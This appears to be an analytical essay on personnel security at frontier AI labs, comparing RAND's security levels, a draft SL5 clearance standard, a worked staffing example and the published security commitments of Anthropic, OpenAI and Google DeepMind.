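Critics of secrecy argue that companies also use it to hide their failures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a modest example. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. In a fuller, private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two, and they found out only because an outsider had read the private version.

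The best reply is that disclosure can also be dangerous, because a report on how Anthropic speeds up its research could help other developers do the same and further speed up the race that worries safety researchers. The company can also show sensitive evidence to a few trusted people without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues recommend this for insider threats. They would have labs describe their defences to regulators in a confidential annex and reserve public reports for misbehaviour by the models themselves.

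But this reply depends on the lab letting someone independent see the evidence. METR can read Anthropic's private figures because Anthropic allows it, and Gyges points out that the company can withdraw that permission. The British MPs had no such access. Anthropic could have let a few of them, or a technical adviser they trusted, read the full report in a secure room without taking copies. The risk of a leak would have been small, and Parliament would not have had to take the company's word for what it had removed.

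## What published security plans ask for and what labs say they do

Two plans from 2026 describe in detail what working at a heavily protected AI lab would involve. One, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, lists measures for each of RAND's five security levels, and the other is an industry group's draft standard for the highest level, SL5. The labs' public promises are much less specific.

### RAND's measures for staff

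At SL1, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask little of staff beyond a non-disclosure agreement that explicitly covers algorithmic insights. Each later level adds more:

| Level | Measure | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Security awareness training | Researchers with access to insights |
| SL2 | Exit procedures: end access, recover devices, confirm that no data remains in personal accounts | All departing staff and contractors |
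| SL2 | Protection for people who report security concerns | All staff |
| SL3 | Background screening of new hires | Relevant roles, such as security and insight-heavy research |
| SL3 | Software that flags unusual behaviour, and random checks of desks and devices | People who work with insights |
| SL3 | Formal compartments, with codewords and separate non-disclosure agreements | Each compartment's members |
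| SL4 | Reporting relationships that could create conflicts or a risk of coercion | Staff with access to the most sensitive insights |
| SL4 | Approval for international travel | Staff with access to insights |
| SL4 | Review of papers, blog posts and social media profiles | Anything that might touch on sensitive work |
| SL4 | Compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, so that a stand-in may notice misuse | High-privilege roles |
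| SL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check | Staff with access to specific insights |
| SL5 | No remote work | Any task that involves insights |
| SL5 | Housing on or beside the site, if the lab requires it | Staff who hold critical insights |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that security-conscious defence contractors already maintain measures like those at SL3. An AI lab could therefore reach that level by copying existing practice, although staff would notice the constraints.

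SL4 is much more intrusive. A surveillance programme would combine building-entry logs with records of trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of staff messages. Guards could search bags when people leave secure rooms. The lab would plant slightly altered training recipes in its documents, so that a leaked copy would reveal who had received it. The altered recipes could mislead safety researchers who use those documents to work out why a model behaves as it does, so the lab would need to give its safety reviewers the true versions.

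At SL5, the lab would limit access to people cleared by a single country and allow "no routine sharing" with foreign-national staff. This is close to a nationality ban, which a US lab could probably adopt only if the government required it.

The experts behind the study agreed on the basic measures at SL1 and SL2 and on the need for compartments and personnel security. They split over measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or a lab's culture. Both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and that strong measures would do this harm, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets justified the disruption.

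To settle that disagreement, a lab would need to estimate what its secrets are worth and how much work it would lose by protecting them, which more security expertise won't provide. The study gives no figures for either. At most two panel members came from AI research or safety, so the panel had little direct experience of the work these measures would slow down.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier labs, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the group's standard and covers only measures that take years to prepare. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but the draft states that this doesn't imply endorsement.

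The draft describes a private clearance scheme in which a lab would assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custody of model weights.

| Tier | Vetting | What staff agree to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long disclosure form modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire | Non-disclosure and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs |
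| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Also giving notice of travel and following two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | The form and interviews | Also special rules for handling weights and restrictions after leaving |

The lab would re-screen people every 18 months at SenL-1, falling to every 13 months at SenL-5. It would also re-screen anyone who moved to a job in a higher tier or whose behaviour triggered a warning. These checks would be far more frequent than the government's old reinvestigations, but they still wouldn't reveal a relationship that leaves no record.

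Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance but concede that private vetting is "inherently limited". They say labs may also need government involvement, through classified contracts, information-sharing or new legal powers, and leave open whether a lab could reach SL5 without it.

A classified contract would bring government security clearances, but only for the staff who work on it. Information-sharing with the government could expose an applicant's hidden contacts, and a new law could authorise checks that state law now restricts. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to help labs reach SL5, with personnel security as one of its five areas.

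The draft also leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether state privacy laws would allow the monitoring it describes. Both questions matter a great deal to labs in California. The restrictions on people who leave could also be unenforceable there if they stopped someone from joining a competitor.

The two plans differ in how widely they apply and in what they ask of staff:

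| | RAND's measures up to SL5 | SL5 Standard, first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mostly people with access to insights the lab has chosen to protect | Every employee, in five tiers |
| Personal relationships | Those that could create conflicts or coercion, reported by people with the most sensitive access | Foreign contacts, reported from SenL-3 upwards |
| Travel | Approval for staff with access to insights, and possible bans for the most sensitive roles | Notice from SenL-4 upwards |
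| Foreign staff | No routine access to the most protected insights | No equivalent standard for screening them yet |
| Government's role | Probably needed for clearances at SL5 | Possibly needed, because private vetting is limited |

The draft standard is stricter for ordinary employees than RAND's measures are, because all of them would have to fill in the disclosure form. It is more lenient for the people who know the most, since it lacks RAND's travel bans and on-site housing, though later versions could add them.

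### A lab of 2,000 people

The following example shows how many people each measure would affect in a hypothetical lab. It assumes that the lab has 2,000 staff in five tiers:

- Tier 1 has 1,000 people in jobs such as sales and finance, with no access to research secrets.
- Tier 2 has 550 engineers and researchers who work only with released models and published methods.
- Tier 3 has 300 researchers who know a restricted method or work with an unreleased model.
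- Tier 4 has 110 administrators and research leads who can reach several compartments.
- Tier 5 has 40 engineers who can move or repair weight files.

The tiers follow the draft standard's general idea, but the headcounts and job descriptions are invented. In the example, the 450 people in tiers 3 to 5 have access to insights, and the 150 in tiers 4 and 5 also have the most sensitive access and the high-privilege roles.

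| Measure | Plan | Applied to everyone | Applied by tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit procedures and protection for people who report concerns | RAND, SL2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Awareness training | RAND, SL2 | 2,000 | 450 |
| Screening and behavioural monitoring | RAND, SL3 | 2,000 | 450 |
| Travel approval and publication review | RAND, SL4 | 2,000 | 450 |
| Relationship reporting and duty rotation | RAND, SL4 | 2,000 | 150 |
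| No remote work | RAND, SL5 | 2,000 | 450 |
| Government clearance and possible on-site housing | RAND, SL5 | 2,000 | 150 |
| Disclosure form and regular re-screening | SL5 Standard | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Foreign-contact reports and limits on second jobs | SL5 Standard | 2,000 | 450 |
| Interviews and notice of travel | SL5 Standard | 2,000 | 150 |
| Restrictions after leaving | SL5 Standard | 2,000 | 40 |

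Applying RAND's measures by tier would exempt 1,550 people, or 78% of the lab, from screening, monitoring and travel approval. Training is the only measure in the table worth extending beyond its tier, because it costs little and a recruiter might approach an assistant who manages an executive's calendar.

The number of people in tier 3 matters most. If everyone in tier 2 could read the same restricted documents, the 450 would become 1,000, and tiering would exempt only half the lab.

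The draft standard's tiers would reduce re-screening only a little, because even the lowest tier requires it every 18 months. If all 2,000 people were on that schedule, the lab would re-screen about 1,333 a year (2,000 × 12/18), compared with about 1,846 on the 13-month schedule. If the lab re-screened only tiers 3 to 5, it would have at most 415 cases a year.

RAND's clearance rule would affect fewer people but could damage research more. If 40% of the 150 people in tiers 4 and 5 weren't US citizens, 60 people, possibly including some who lead safety teams, would probably be ineligible for clearances and lose access to the most protected work.

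The draft standard also requires any computer that can reach protected information over the network to be in a secure room, with at least two authorised people present at all times. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without a SenL-5 escort, so even SenL-4 staff need one. These requirements would be hard to follow in practice.

In the example, the 410 people in tiers 3 and 4 would need escorts whenever they worked with protected information. If one escort could watch ten people, the lab would need 41 escorts to cover a full day's work, but only 40 people there qualify. Either the lab would have to give many more people the highest clearance, which would defeat the purpose of the tiers, or the Task Force would have to relax the rule.

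### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly at SL4 once AI can replace a lab's whole research staff at competitive cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. At that stage, not even a malicious chief executive should be able to get significant help from the lab's models in causing a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

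Anthropic's own plan for that stage is less definite. The company says it will pursue ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by staff. Its detailed security goals are in a separate public roadmap, and it describes them as targets it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

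Anthropic's firmer promise is to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 standard, which it applies to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. An earlier version of the policy judged ASL-3 security by whether it protected weights against "non-state attackers". Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" state-compromised insiders. Anthropic then narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state.

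Anthropic's firmest security promise therefore doesn't seem to cover an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The company may well have defences against such a person, but it hasn't promised that they would work.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace of development. This argument is reasonable for expensive security such as SL4, because a foreign service that couldn't steal Anthropic's model might steal a similar one from a rival. But it isn't a reason for a lab to avoid firm promises about cheap measures, such as ending people's access when they leave.

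In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of security measures that included clearance levels, compartments and an insider-threat programme. The company also planned to require more than one person's approval for access to weights, plant fake weights as bait and sweep its offices for listening devices. It said many measures on the list were already in place but did not specify which.

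In March 2026 Anthropic posted a policy against retaliation that also lets staff ask informally about possible breaches of its safety rules. In April it reported that it had launched the security research projects.

### How the three labs compare

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published frameworks, which may have changed since the 2025 versions described here. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required security controls for models whose capabilities the company rated "High". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind said such measures would protect society effectively only if other developers adopted similar ones.

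| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised or recommended | At least ASL-3 protections; AI searches of development logs for insider threats | Security controls for "High" capability models (2025) | SL2 to SL4, depending on capability (2025) |
| Reported as done | Security research projects launched; anti-retaliation policy posted | Restricted project groups, fingerprint locks and offline computers, according to the Financial Times | Access limits, transfer logs and travel restrictions at Google, according to prosecutors in the Ding case |
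| Checked by an outsider | METR attacked some systems that monitor AI agents | Apollo's agreement gives it access to some monitoring systems | The Ding prosecution exposed weaknesses in Google's controls |

None of these outside checks was a full review of how a lab vets or monitors its staff, and prosecutors examined Google's controls only because someone had got past them. Anthropic's policy does provide for outside review of its risk reports, which are supposed to cover the log searches and security projects, so a reviewer could check whether the company's insider controls work.

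The three labs don't appear to publish how many people can access their weights, how deeply they vet those people or how often they re-screen them. Outsiders can therefore only estimate which security level a lab has reached. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but said that no lab had stated this publicly.

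*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, goes further and warns that labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. The institute hosts the Task Force, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the draft standard's long list of unsolved problems supports its view. If the speaker's estimate is also right, most labs aren't yet ready to defend against an employee recruited by a state.

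Labs could give outsiders better evidence without helping spies. For example, a lab could publish the percentage of people in sensitive jobs whose screening is up to date and the percentage of departing staff whose access ended by their last day. An outside auditor could check both figures against the lab's records, and neither figure would identify an employee or reveal how a defence works.
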